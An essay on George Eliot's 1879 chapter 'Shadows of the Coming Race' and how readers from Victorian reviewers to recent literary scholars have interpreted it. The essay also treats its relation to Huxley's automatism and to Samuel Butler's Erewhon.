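# The reception of George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", 1879 to 2026

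## What the chapter says and what it drew on

George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans (1819–1880), the English novelist who wrote *Middlemarch*. Her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), contains eighteen essays and character sketches. The seventeenth, "Shadows of the Coming Race", is a comic quarrel between two friends over whether machines will replace humanity. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite this short chapter as an early warning. Whether it is one depends a good deal on who is speaking and how serious he is.

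### The book and its narrator

The speaker is Theophrastus, a narrator Eliot invented and named after the pupil of Aristotle who wrote a famous series of character sketches. In the opening piece of Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, he describes himself as a bachelor with awkward feet and a long upper lip, whose only published work failed, so that people point him out as the author of "a book you have probably not seen". He also warns that foolish reasoning tends "to seem good to the foolish reasoner". "Shadows of the Coming Race" comes sixteen chapters later, and his own reasoning in it is extravagant.

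Eliot's partner, the critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes, sent the manuscript to the publisher Blackwood on 21 November 1878 and died nine days later, according to the literary scholar Helen Small's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Small also reports, from Nancy Henry's edition of *Impressions*, that the last two pieces were originally in the opposite order, which would have put "Shadows" at the end of the book. In the printed version it comes before "The Modern Hep! Hep! Hep!", an essay on the Jews and on nationality in which Eliot seems to Small to speak for herself and no longer as Theophrastus.

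### The quarrel

Theophrastus's friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation", tries to cheer him up when he is downcast at the filthy work by which people earn their bread. In Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", Trost assures him that "all this will soon be done by machinery." But Trost extends the promise to so much of human labour that it makes him start to wish for "an occasional famine of invention". Theophrastus fears that the humble jobs might disappear while the world still contains people unfit for the exalted ones, which he says educated people already do badly.

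His first example is a real machine he has seen at the Bank of England, which tests sovereigns, the gold pound coins of the day. He calls it a "little steel Rhadamanthus", after the judge of the dead in Greek myth. It balances each coin for an instant and sends it to right or left. According to the Science Museum Group's *Model of the balance used for weighing and sorting coins*, William Cotton, later the Bank's governor, patented this balance in 1842, when wear had left much of the coinage below its legal weight. It was first used in 1844 and weighed twenty-three sovereigns a minute, dropping full-weight and light coins into separate compartments, according to a biographical notice of Cotton on the genealogical site The Peerage.

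Small dates the Bank's machines to 1851, but according to the Science Museum Group, that is the year the Royal Mint adopted an improved version. The Royal Mint Museum's *automatic balance* explains that the Mint's balances sorted coins into light, heavy and correct. Eliot's "right or left" describes only two outcomes, so it fits the Bank's machine rather than the Mint's.

So the coin-weighing balance had been in use for over thirty years when Eliot wrote. Its history also gives some support to both friends. At the Mint, the balances took over a job that men called sizers had done by hand, a small example of what Theophrastus fears. But someone still had to stack the coins in the feeder and keep it from running empty, which would damage the mechanism, and this closely fits Trost's view that machines need people to tend them.

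Theophrastus goes on to instruments he has only heard about: gauges for imperceptible heat, needles that record the speed of a person's reactions, and "a machine for drawing the right conclusion", which someone will doubtless improve into "an automaton for finding true premises". Sally Shuttleworth (2024), in *George Eliot among the Machines*, argues that Eliot had in mind the "Logical Piano" of the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons. The operator entered premises on a keyboard and the machine displayed what was consistent with them. Eliot does not name Jevons, so this is Shuttleworth's inference, but it suits the joke, since such a machine cannot check whether its premises are true. Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026) quotes Jevons's remark that mind seemed able "to create its own rival" in "an insensible machine". Shuttleworth also connects the recording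 needles with the self-registering apparatus Eliot could have seen in the physiological laboratories she visited.

Overwhelmed, Theophrastus cries out, "Am I already in the shadow of the Coming Race?" The phrase comes from *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by Eliot's friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton, in which a traveller finds an underground people who command a mysterious energy called vril and may one day come up and displace humans. Bulwer-Lytton's underground people are living beings, much like humans but stronger. Eliot took the title and the idea of a superior race that may replace humans, but her race consists of steel machines. Her argument about machines is closer to the one in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872).

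Trost answers that machines are our slaves and that "when we cease, they cease". He calls them "extensions of the human organism", stronger limbs and subtler finger-tips. He says they bring reports that only we can read, and that each new machine takes new human skill to build and feed.

Theophrastus turns his friend Trost's opinions against him. Trost has often claimed that machines will need less tending as they improve, so Theophrastus asks why they should not come to have "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", either because someone builds these in or because the machines evolve them. Looking ahead "a thousand years or so", he pictures a polite parliament of machines. One member discharges an electric current at the member opposite, without animosity, and the discharge mechanically alters the national budget. None of the machines is aware of anything, and Theophrastus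 sees no loss in that, since he considers consciousness "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things".

Trost angrily denies having said any such thing. He holds that humanity will be the "nervous centre" of the whole mechanical system, and that subtler machines will prompt subtler thinking. Once pressing a brass button can clear London's refuse, he says, a multitude of brains will be free for higher study, including study of the vortices concerned "in the production of epic poems". Small finds this as absurd as anything on the other side and thinks the satire undermines both men. Trost's reply still contains a serious claim, that machines open up more work than they take away, enough to occupy minds for "many generations, perhaps aeons".

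Theophrastus meekly concedes that he is the duller of the two, but claims this as an advantage. He argues that the more energy a creature has, the harder it is for it to imagine its own death, whereas "a reflective carp" can easily imagine a world without carp. Then he makes his long speech.

### The argument and its weak steps

Without the carp, and the demons and djinns who follow it, his case runs like this:

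1. Machines need less human attention as they improve.
2. Each invention lights the way to others, and each new combination of parts does things its inventor did not foresee.
3. So there will at length be a self-reproducing machine, one that finds its own material, makes good its own wear and multiplies "by some process of fission or budding". It may come by design or as "an unforeseen result".
4. Well before then, humans will have declined. Most will have grown feeble for want of anything to do, and the clever few will have overstrained their nerves trying to follow what the machines discover.
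5. Consciousness does no work in the body, so a machine without it is at no disadvantage.
6. Natural selection preserves whatever persists best and is most capable of absorbing new material.
7. Natural selection therefore "must drive men altogether out of the field", and the planet fills with beings "blind and deaf as the inmost rock" that carry out operations as intricate as human language, with nobody there to notice.

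The third step is a leap, because a machine can need less and less attention forever without reaching the point of needing none. Theophrastus covers the gap by shifting the burden of proof, asking Trost to "show me why" such a machine should not appear one day. If Trost cannot, it follows only that the machine is possible. Yet the next sentence begins "This last stage having been reached", and from there on Theophrastus describes what "must" and "will" happen. Small identifies the same fault, a jump from processes nobody can know about to emphatic statements of what will follow from them.

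Step 7 relies on natural selection, which requires more than the reproduction in step 6. The copies must also differ, pass on their differences, and compete for something scarce. Theophrastus says that the machines will evolve, but not how their offspring vary or what they and the humans are competing for. The economist Alfred Marshall had filled in part of this around 1867, when he described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that makes others like itself. Its descendants "may vary slightly", and the ones best at getting fuel run longest. Marshall's paper, which Taylor and Dorin quote in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, was not published until 1994, so Eliot is unlikely to have known it.

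In step 4, Theophrastus needs two opposite causes for humanity's decline, too little work for most people and too much for the rest. The second is the nearest he comes to answering Trost's point about aeons of new study. He accepts that the work will exist but says it will be more than human nerves can stand. If everyone decayed before the machines could reproduce, the machines would run down and Trost would be right. So Theophrastus keeps a handful of "rare inventors, calculators, and speculators" in good health until the self-reproducing machines arrive, and only then lets them fade, "like the flame of a candle in the sunlight".

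### Why consciousness is an "idle parasite"

The idea in step 5 was publicly debated in the 1870s. The biologist T. H. Huxley defended automatism, the doctrine that living bodies work as machines and that consciousness accompanies their actions without causing them, in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874).

Huxley's evidence included a frog that, with the front of its brain removed, croaks only when someone strokes a certain patch of its back. He also cited a French ex-sergeant, a patient of a Dr Mesnet, who fell into abnormal states in which he seemed insensible to most of what was around him. In one of these he began a letter on the top sheet of a pile of ten. Mesnet kept pulling away the sheet he was writing on, and the man carried on with the next, until the fifth held only his signature. The man then appeared to reread the letter, making corrections on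 the blank page where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man unconscious. But if so much apparently purposeful behaviour could occur without awareness, he saw no evidence that awareness caused such behaviour at other times. He proposed that an animal's consciousness has no more effect on its body than a steam-whistle has on the locomotive. He thought the same reasoning held for people, whom he called "conscious automata" and parts of "the great series of causes and effects".

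Eliot names nobody, but the resemblance to Theophrastus's "grand sequence of things" is clear. He even has his own version of the whistle, describing human minds looking on at work only to "spring a rattle here or blow a trumpet there".

Eliot could easily have come across the doctrine of conscious automatism. The Spectator quoted the steam-whistle passage in November 1874, and Suzy Anger's *The Poetry of Conscious Automatism* (2024) describes a theory that took hold of philosophy, literature and popular culture. Lewes, who lived with Eliot, also wrote about it. His *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877) has a section called "Animal Automatism", in which, as Taylor and Dorin quote him, he asks "whether animals are machines" and in what sense feeling can be "an agent in organic processes".

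William James criticized the doctrine within weeks of Lewes's posting the manuscript. His *Are We Automata?* (1879) pointed out that consciousness has evolved slowly through the animal series, as useful organs do, which suggests that it has a use. This is a problem for Theophrastus, who relies on natural selection in step 6 and assumes in step 5 that selection has let a useless consciousness persist for ages. It doesn't refute him, because a by-product can persist if it does the organism little harm.

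Theophrastus's argument also depends on Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a locomotive's whistle, which can be removed without stopping the engine. He gives no reason for thinking this comparison is the right one. Huxley also wrote that the brain produces sensation as an iron rod, when hammered, produces heat, and nobody can hammer the rod without heating it. If consciousness is like that heat, machines busy with "mute orations" and "mute rhapsodies" might turn out to be conscious whether or not it did them any good.

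Small cites the critic Ian Duncan, who traces Theophrastus's silent planet to another scientific idea. The physicist John Tyndall and others had revived the hypothesis that, at the level of molecules, life is continuous with the formation of minerals. Tyndall wanted to bring the living and the non-living together, but Theophrastus uses the continuity to imagine a planet where only the non-living remains.

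### "Nobody really holds them"

Trost calls all this "Absurd!" Theophrastus replies that the supposition is logical and "well argued from the premises". "Whose premises?" Trost demands, afraid that they may be his. "Heaven forbid!" says Theophrastus. He says they were flying about in the air "with other germs" and settled among his "melancholy fancies", and that "Nobody really holds them." The chapter ends with his explanation that they are to real belief what walking on your head for a show is to running away from an explosion or hurrying to catch a train.

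He has been preparing this exit for some time by attributing his premises to others. He has "heard you contend" the premise about tending. Consciousness is a mere stumbling on the way to unconscious perfection "as I have been given to understand", and the minerals transform themselves "as we are now told". He has therefore claimed only that the conclusion follows from these premises, and by his own account he has been showing where certain fashionable opinions lead.

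"Nobody really holds them" is doubtful as a description of the 1870s. Huxley called his view "this conviction of mine" and wrote that logical consequences were "the scarecrows of fools and the beacons of wise men". But Theophrastus is judging belief by what people do when something is at stake. A man who hurries for a train behaves as if his wanting to catch it made a difference. An automatist could reply that an automaton would hurry too, and the joke does not rule that out.

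Critics disagree about how much of this Eliot herself believed. In the chapter, Theophrastus disavows only the premises of his long speech. He began with a different worry, about people who can do only the kind of work that machines are taking over, and he does not retract it.

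## How it was read in 1879, and the charge that it copied Samuel Butler

### The reviews

Two London weeklies reviewed *Impressions* on 7 June 1879, and neither mentioned "Shadows". The Spectator's *George Eliot's New Book* complained mostly about Theophrastus, the bachelor narrator. The reviewer took the book's opinions to be Eliot's own, with only a "slight change of costume", and thought the costume made her clumsy. He found the narrator "very superfluous" and thought the device brought out her weakness for pedantic phrases. The review admiringly quotes long passages on flattery, bad temper and the Midland countryside, but still concludes that the book "has greatly disappointed us".

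The planet of unconscious machines is more or less Eliot's own forecast if Theophrastus speaks for her, as the reviewer thought, but not if he is a character whose reasoning she is mocking. The reviewer never applied this idea to the chapter.

A week later the Spectator returned to the book, this time as moral philosophy. *George Eliot's Ideal Ethics* objected to her habit of judging conduct by its effect on society. It argued that a society is worth preserving only for the kind of individual life that goes on in it, and that bees and ants already show what co-operation looks like when nothing else counts. The article doesn't mention Theophrastus's parliament of machines, which would have suited this argument well because its members co-operate perfectly and have no inner life.

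The critic Joseph Jacobs wrote the other review of 7 June, which appeared in the Athenaeum and which his *George Eliot* reprints. He thought that science had been getting into Eliot's art for years and had now killed it. Her characters were admirable dissections, "but life has fled under the scalpel." He also measured her sentences, finding one of twenty-two lines and estimating the average at about eight. He discussed the closing essay on the Jews at some length but passed over the chapter just before it, "Shadows of the Coming Race", although its thermopiles and natural selection would have been obvious evidence for his case.

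Other papers were kinder, or at least more puzzled. The Saturday Review decided that the book neither helped nor harmed Eliot's literary reputation. The Westminster Review's *Theophrastus Such* called it "a very difficult book to review", while the Edinburgh Review recalled a living author who had once thought that Eliot might some day equal Jane Austen. The Academy noticed the book too, and in August the London Echo's *The Impressions of Theophrastus Such* discussed her style and her interest in Judaism. The critics in two weeklies, both attentive and looking for what was new in late Eliot, didn't think the chapter worth mentioning. Other reviews may have mentioned it, since the Westminster gave the book twelve pages and the Edinburgh sixteen, which left plenty of room for a remark about machines.

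### "A most barefaced crib"

The sharpest early comment on "Shadows" is in a private letter of 24 September 1879 from Eliza Savage to her close friend Samuel Butler (1835–1902), the author of *Erewhon*. Savage helped to run a women's club in Berners Street, London. She wrote that neither she nor anybody at the club could read *Theophrastus Such*, though they had kept it for four weeks and "everybody made a show of beginning to read it". The only bit "in the least readable", she said, was "a most barefaced crib" from *Erewhon*.

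She doesn't name the chapter, but no other chapter fits. There are reasons to doubt her opinion, though. By her own account she had given up on most of the book. Much of her letter is comic (she describes curing the club's debts by prayer), and she was trying to please Butler, a friend who felt the world undervalued him. He had given Eliot "an opportunity for helping herself", she told him, "greatly to the advantage of her readers."

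Butler came to agree with Savage. In *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Taylor and Dorin trace the accusation to a letter he wrote on 10 June 1880 and to an entry on Eliot in his notebooks. They suggest that Savage may have planted the idea in his mind, and they cite the literary scholar U. C. Knoepflmacher for the possibility that her intentions were "somewhat convoluted". Savage could have been right about the borrowing whatever her motives, so comparing the two texts is a better test.

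### What Butler had written

Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler begins with the pride people take in "the wonderful improvements which are daily taking place" in machinery, and then asks what these improvements mean for the human race.

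In Taylor and Dorin's summary of the letter, Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, that people were giving them more and more power to regulate themselves, and that we were therefore creating our own successors. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be comfortable enough, because the machines would need people to feed them, mend them and produce their young. But the machines' reproductive organs might develop too. Butler therefore recommended destroying every machine, and said that if people found this impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun.

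Two years later Butler tried the opposite view. In "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), which he sent from London to the same New Zealand newspaper, he described machines as extra limbs that we have added to our bodies and that have made us what we are: "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship".

He developed the argument most fully in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller in an unknown country whose people have got rid of their machines. Three chapters give extracts from the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The second, *The Machines—Continued*, addresses the objection that machines cannot breed. The treatise's author replies that anything which systematically produces machines is a reproductive system, and that most machines are already made by other machines. He grants that people make them do it, but points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the humble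 bee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He also considers the objection that machines do not produce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. He answers that a steam engine is "a city or society", in which each part has its own special breeders and the assembly of the parts is one more department of the system.

This is a more careful argument than anything Theophrastus offers, and it found serious readers later, among them the mathematician Alan Turing.

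### The two side by side

Eliot's and Butler's texts have a lot in common. In both, machines breed, improve by something like Darwinian evolution and overtake humanity. Both even include the same dispute about whether machines will remain our servants. Trost says that machines are our slaves. Butler's treatise-writer reports people who insist that man will always be "the ruling spirit and the machine the servant", and he answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

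The details of reproduction differ, though. Theophrastus's self-reproducing machine is a single thing that splits or buds, whereas Butler's treatise-writer says that "we are misled by considering any complicated machine as a single thing." He also explains how natural selection could act on machines, which Theophrastus never does. Machines cannot fight one another, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them." People build the better ones and scrap the worse, and anyone who refuses falls behind competitors who don't. If Eliot was working from *Erewhon*, she left out the passages that would have repaired her narrator's argument. She might have done so deliberately, since Theophrastus is not supposed to reason well, but a plagiarist would probably have kept them.

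The two works are closer on human decay. *Erewhon* warns that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that physically weak people would survive as well as strong ones, until the human body became a rudiment. The people in "Shadows" grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" from idleness rather than from the survival of the weak, but a reader who knew *Erewhon* would have been reminded of it.

These feeble people meet different fates in the two books. In Butler they mostly live on as servants, pets or vermin. The treatise-writer wonders whether man may become "a sort of parasite upon the machines", an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". A contributor to The Spectator (1900) remembered Butler for the prophecy that people would become subject to their inventions, until machines employed "mannery" as men now employ machinery. Theophrastus goes further and imagines machines replacing humans altogether,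 with none left even to serve.

Eliot's and Butler's treatment of the dependence between humans and machines complicates the argument for both sides. Trost's "when we cease, they cease" closely resembles "were mankind to cease, the machines would be as badly off or even worse" in Butler's letter of 1863. Trost's claim that machines are extensions of the human organism is the whole idea of "Lucubratio Ebria". Both pieces came out in a newspaper on the other side of the world, where Eliot is very unlikely to have seen them, so it seems that two writers could come this close by accident. But Eliot could have found versions of both of Trost's main points in *Erewhon*. Its treatise presents man and machines as indispensable to each other, and a second Erewhonian writer answers it by treating machines as limbs outside the body.

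Eliot could not have found her treatment of consciousness in *Erewhon*. Its treatise-writer worries that machines may become conscious. He reasons that they have little consciousness now, but so did the lower animals from which we descend, and he already writes of the machines' "wrath" when people neglect them. In "Shadows" the machines never become conscious, and are better for it. This idea depends on automatism, which Huxley made notorious in 1874, two years after *Erewhon*. Butler came close to it in 1863, when he counted freedom from feeling among the advantages of machines, but he did not make consciousness useless in humans as well. Theophrastus also uses "parasite" for consciousness itself, whereas Butler uses it for man.

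The two books also differ on what people should do about machines. Butler's treatise-writer says that people would now die without any machines, so "we should destroy as many of them as we can possibly dispense with", and quickly, although he expects this to cause "infinite suffering". Theophrastus proposes no policy. The closest he comes is wishing for "an occasional famine of invention", and he does so before he has thought of machines that reproduce.

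### Coincidence, borrowing or a joke about borrowing

Taylor and Dorin think that Eliot could have developed these ideas without Butler. She read the *Origin* within days of its publication. She had been close friends with the philosopher Herbert Spencer, an early advocate of evolution, since the early 1850s, and she came to know the Darwins in the late 1860s.

The separate ideas also predated Butler. The narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) calls it "the mystery of mysteries" to see "machines making machines" in industrial Manchester. In an 1860 review of Darwin, the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by supposing that boats could have offspring. Builders would keep the best sorts, and the original boat would diversify into the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Alfred Marshall's paper on a machine with descendants came a few years later, well before *Erewhon*.

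This shows that the separate ideas were easy to find, but it doesn't quite show that Eliot combined them herself. Gray's boats are no threat to people, and Marshall was trying to explain how a mechanism could learn and reason. The complete story, in which machines breed and evolve while people decay and lose their place, had appeared seven years before *Impressions* in *Erewhon*, a well-known English novel. In April 1873 an Examiner reviewer already saw "danger of our having too many imitations" of *Erewhon* and *The Coming Race*, in a review reprinted in *Documents in the History of Science Fiction*.

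Eliot also had a particular reason to notice *Erewhon*, because many readers took the anonymous book for her friend Bulwer-Lytton's sequel to *The Coming Race*. When Butler's name became public two months later, sales fell by 90 per cent, according to Taylor and Dorin. Some people then suspected Butler of plagiarizing Bulwer-Lytton. He protested that he had finished *Erewhon*, except for the last twenty pages and a few sentences, before he saw the first advertisement for *The Coming Race*, and the Christchurch letter shows that the machines, at least, were his own idea. Butler therefore knew from experience that one book can resemble another without copying it, but he still readily suspected Eliot of copying his.

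The literary scholar Marc Redfield, whom Taylor and Dorin cite, has suggested that Eliot may have been deliberately plagiarizing Butler, himself a supposed plagiarist. Her title points to Bulwer-Lytton while her argument resembles Butler's, which repeats the public's confusion of the two writers in 1872. *Impressions* also deals with the ownership of ideas elsewhere, including in a fable about beasts debating the origin of the honeycomb, which The Spectator's reviewer found "very cumbersome". Taylor and Dorin quote Theophrastus's remark about premises flying about in the air as a fair description of the 1870s, but it could equally be Eliot's hint that she knew where she had got hers. They consider Redfield's theory less fanciful than it first appears, but say it goes far beyond what anyone can prove.

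They allow that Eliot was possibly, "and perhaps likely", alluding to *Erewhon*. That seems right, since she lived among people who talked about new books, and this one had briefly been taken for the work of a friend. But "barefaced crib" is too strong for a chapter that drops Butler's best arguments, reverses his view of machine consciousness and has humans die out, where he had them survive. Savage was quick to notice resemblances, and she had no reason to look for differences.

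She might have mentioned another resemblance, that Butler did not believe his argument either, or said he didn't. Some critics had read the machine chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense, and Butler wrote to Darwin to correct this (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). He called the idea of machines supplanting humanity an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first worked out "for mere fun". He had used it in the novel to show "how easy it is to be plausible". His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by arguing from analogies with nature. He had not explained this earlier, partly because the novel was heretical enough already and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the fun.

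Butler had an obvious motive for saying so, since he admired Darwin and feared he had offended him. He may also have been more interested in the joke than he admitted, since he wrote it up four times in nine years. Taylor and Dorin treat the views in the treatise as representative of Butler's own thinking because he kept returning to them. But the letter describes the method of the chapters well enough. An invented author reasons from familiar machines to a monstrous conclusion by steps that each sound reasonable, and the reader has to find the mistake. Eliot never saw the letter, but she used Theophrastus in the same way.

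## Neglect, and the return of the chapter among literary scholars

### A book that few people read

Eliza Savage's club kept *Impressions* for four weeks without finishing it, and later readers had little more patience with it. In March 1879, nearly four months after Lewes's death, Eliot herself wrote that she was "dissatisfied" with the book and proposed suppressing it until she could rework it, as the Eliot biographer Rosemary Ashton recounts in a 1995 review. Blackwood persuaded her to go ahead, and it sold respectably. It stayed available afterwards in collected sets. Harper & Brothers, for instance, bound it with her miscellaneous essays in an edition of her *Complete Works*, so anyone who bought the whole set for *Middlemarch* also owned "Shadows".

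Ashton was reviewing two new annotated editions, Nancy Henry's of 1994 and D. J. Enright's of 1995. She wrote that until then the book had "not been much read", even by scholars. In 1879 *Blackwood's Magazine* advertised the book as *The Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, and Eliot objected to the "The". Critics kept using the wrong title for over a century, which supports Ashton's claim. Ashton admitted she had used it too, and Enright's edition repeated it.

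The new editions didn't win many people over. Ashton was glad to have them but still found the book "tendentious, often laboured, and sometimes downright tedious". Twenty years after Henry's edition, S. Pearl Brilmyer complained in *The Natural History of My Inward Self* (2014) that the book had attracted little scholarly attention and was missing even from studies of Eliot and science. Rosemarie Bodenheimer opened *George Eliot's Last Stand* (2016), an article on the book, by admitting that it "can be a pretty dreary book". In *The Lesser-Read George Eliot* (2019), Charles Petzold marked the 200th anniversary of Eliot's birth by reading five of her books that he had neglected, including *Impressions*. He wrote that only one of the five was readily available in a modern edition (presumably *Romola*, a novel).

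One cause of the neglect is that *Impressions* is not a novel. Ashton thinks Eliot needed room for characters to act on one another, which a sketch does not give them. In "So Young!", a former prodigy who still thinks of himself as surprisingly young marries an older woman so that he can go on being the youngest person he knows. A novel would have gone on to follow the marriage. Another cause is that the book is full of private jokes and learned puns. Even Henry, who tracked down many of the allusions, found it hard to say what readers Eliot had in mind beyond herself, Lewes and a few classicist friends. Ashton adds that Eliot's reputation fell in the 1890s and 1900s, when readers thought even her novels heavy and humourless.

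Most of the attention the book did receive went to its closing essay, "The Modern Hep! Hep! Hep!". Brilmyer notes that critics often read this essay apart from the rest, as a plain statement of Eliot's views on the Jewish question. Anyone who read it that way had no need to look at "Shadows", the chapter before it. Ashton's review names six of the eighteen pieces but not "Shadows", much like the two London weeklies of June 1879.

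John Fuerst was an early exception and, like Savage a century earlier, approached the chapter through Samuel Butler. In 1981 he compared Eliot's machines with those in *Erewhon* in a newsletter for Butler scholars. According to Brilmyer, Fuerst thought Eliot had foreseen the digital computer and the kind of symbolic logic behind the first research on artificial intelligence.

### Theophrastus as a naturalist

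Theophrastus calls his project "the natural history of my inward self", and Brilmyer takes the phrase literally. The ancient Theophrastus wrote about plants and stones as well as human types, and Eliot's narrator describes his acquaintances as a naturalist describes animals. He compares Merman, a scholar who turns savage when challenged, to a walrus. He calls a vain author Vorticella, after a single-celled pond creature. He likens himself, awkward in conversation but fluent on paper, to a sea lion, which shambles on land but swims with energy. Brilmyer concludes that Eliot was looking at people as bodies whose particular set of senses cannot detect most of what exists. This goes against the usual picture of her as a novelist of sympathy and the inner life.

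In Brilmyer's reading, "Shadows" takes this idea to its extreme. The machines that replace us descend from instruments built to extend our senses, such as a microphone that picks up a fly's footsteps on the ceiling. They are not conscious, and Eliot playfully imagines a ranking of beings in which consciousness is a burden. For Brilmyer, by the time Theophrastus adopts the viewpoint of his "reflective carp", he seems to have gained the "non-human independence" he said he lacked in the opening chapter. Brilmyer compares the chapter to a fable Nietzsche wrote in 1873, about clever beasts who invent knowledge and soon die out.

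The evidence for this is good across the whole book, but Brilmyer reads too much into the carp. Brilmyer hears in the word the fish, complaint, an old term for speech, and a botanical term for fruit that goes back to the ancient Theophrastus. Complaint is plausible, since *Middlemarch* has a scholar called Carp with associates called Pike and Tench. The fruit seems far-fetched. And a carp that reflects is still conscious, whereas the planet Eliot's narrator describes has "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Such a planet has no point of view, so imagining a carp's brings us no closer to it than imagining the bachelor narrator's.

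### Back to the minerals

Ian Duncan ends *Human Forms* (2019), a book on the novel and evolution, with "Shadows". He connects Theophrastus's silent planet with Tyndall's ideas about life and minerals. As Small summarizes him, he thinks the vision owes less to Darwin than to this older line of thought, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Herder. Gail Marshall adds in her review of the book that Duncan contrasts the chapter with the last sentence of the *Origin*, which contains the phrase "endless forms most beautiful". Darwin looked forward to more and more kinds of living things, whereas on Theophrastus's planet the intricate activity continues after living things have gone.

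Duncan's reading explains why a story about steel machines turns to geology. Theophrastus says the machines will work as "mutely and painlessly" as minerals changing in the earth's crust. He still needs Darwin, because natural selection drives humans out in his account, and he uses the minerals to describe what the planet will be like afterwards.

### Small's parody

Small thinks Eliot was parodying the way people had begun to talk about the future. In her reading, Theophrastus and Trost both enjoy exaggerating, and neither reasons well. She also points out how noisy and physical their quarrel is. Trost says "Pooh!", grumbles, and speaks with a "peculiar nasal note of scorn" while they discuss beings of perfect efficiency. Even the machines give off "the effluvia of the laboratory" in Theophrastus's first vision of them.

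Readers who expect moderation from Eliot often quote a phrase from *Middlemarch*, "the wisdom of balancing claims". Small returns to the scene it comes from, where Will Ladislaw says it while trying to win an argument with his friend Lydgate about political reform. Small argues that even there the phrase is a tactic in a quarrel that neither man expects to end in agreement. "Shadows" also presents a quarrel, but Eliot does not try to balance the claims in it.

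Small argues more broadly that Eliot foresaw the debate about artificial intelligence better than she foresaw the technology. To test this, Small compares "Shadows" with four beliefs that the historian Aaron Benanav described in 2019 as typical of what he called "automation discourse", and finds three of them in the chapter.

Benanav's automation theorists believe that advanced machines are already putting people out of work. Small matches this belief with Theophrastus's fear for "the humbler kinds of work" and his example of the Bank's coin-weighing machine. The match is good, though she shifts his worry slightly. She reads him as fearing that people will lose the means to "get their bread", but in the chapter that phrase describes the nasty jobs they have now. He fears that only exalted work will be left, in a world where some people cannot do it.

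They also treat the limited machines of the present as a sign that machines will soon do nearly everything. This fits Theophrastus best, because he hears of a machine that draws the right conclusion and at once expects another that finds true premises. Small observes that Theophrastus's satire gets some of its authority from the coin-weighing machine, a striking change that had already happened.

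Benanav's third point is that automation ought to free everyone from toil but may turn into a nightmare, because most people must work to live. Small thinks Eliot does more here than anticipate later writers. Many of them feel hope and dread at once, whereas Eliot gives all the dread to Theophrastus and all the hope to Trost, and never reconciles them. This separation makes it easier to see how much each man's forecast depends on his temperament. But Benanav's reason for the nightmare is missing, because Trost never says what the "multitude of brains" he sets free for higher study will live on.

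"Shadows" does not include the belief that a universal basic income is the only answer to mass unemployment. Small mentions this belief in a footnote and does not attribute it to Eliot.

These parallels show that Eliot captured how people argue in a debate that is still going on, but it is less clear whether she predicted its future. Small says that she predicted it correctly, but also that Theophrastus was repeating ideas that had been in circulation for a while. Butler had published both sides of the argument by 1872. If people kept arguing in the same way, a good parody of the debate in the 1870s would fit later decades whether or not its author expected it to.

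Small also compares "Shadows" with *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877) by the German philosopher Ernst Kapp. Kapp held that tools are projections of human organs, and that people learn about themselves from the things they make. He counted language among the tools, and noted that a "character" was originally a mark cut into stone, metal or wood. Small suggests that Eliot did something similar when she gave up the novel for the cruder character sketch, where the workings of language are easier to see. Small presents Theophrastus's pessimism and Trost's optimism as projections too.

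No record shows that Eliot knew Kapp's book, but both writers drew on Ludwig Feuerbach, who explained God as a projection of human nature. Eliot had translated his *The Essence of Christianity*. Small warns against reading too much of this into "a stubbornly slight piece of writing". The closest parallel is probably Trost's remark that machines are "extensions of the human organism", which fits Kapp's own view.

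### Does Eliot want humanity gone?

James Buzard offered a darker reading in a 2015 essay that Small quotes. Theophrastus says that the machines will be more powerful because they won't carry a consciousness that screeches "like a fowl tied head downmost to the saddle of a swift horseman". Buzard thinks Theophrastus is no longer being ironic by this point, and suspects that he, "and perhaps Eliot too", wants the horseman to ride faster, towards "the obsolescence of self-important humanity".

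Small agrees that Theophrastus is not being ironic here, but she calls the speech a performance that Eliot scripted. Anyone who attributes his opinion to Eliot, even tentatively, overlooks that Trost argues back throughout and that both men are comically extreme.

Buzard has some support in the text. Theophrastus begins by worrying about people with miserable jobs, but soon he is complaining of "screaming consciousnesses" that fuss over "every petty ant-like performance", and he seems to be enjoying himself. Trost has no good answer. He comes closest when he promises freed minds the "exquisite enjoyment" of high speculation, which Eliot makes ridiculous. Brilmyer's examples show contempt for self-importance throughout the rest of *Impressions* too. In an earlier chapter, a mollusc has no sense of being soft and lowly, and inwardly objects to every creature more solid than itself.

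But there is more evidence on Small's side. Theophrastus ends by saying that nobody really holds his premises. Eliot also tried to distance herself from him. According to Ashton, she suggested to Blackwood on 22 March 1879 that the title page might read "Edited by George Eliot". Ashton compares this to Thomas Carlyle's *Sartor Resartus*, where a sceptical editor presents the writings of a rhapsodic professor. Blackwood's edition did not use the wording, but the suggestion would have been odd if she wanted readers to take Theophrastus's opinions as hers.

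The distance between Eliot and Theophrastus varies through the book. Ashton thinks he "surely speaks for her" in the early chapters, where he recalls a Midlands childhood like Eliot's and admits that he may be absurd without knowing it. George Saintsbury, reviewing the book for the Academy in 1879, called him "little more than a disembodied shadow with a name attached to it", and Bodenheimer partly sympathizes with the complaint. If he is barely a character, it is harder to tell which opinions are his and not Eliot's.

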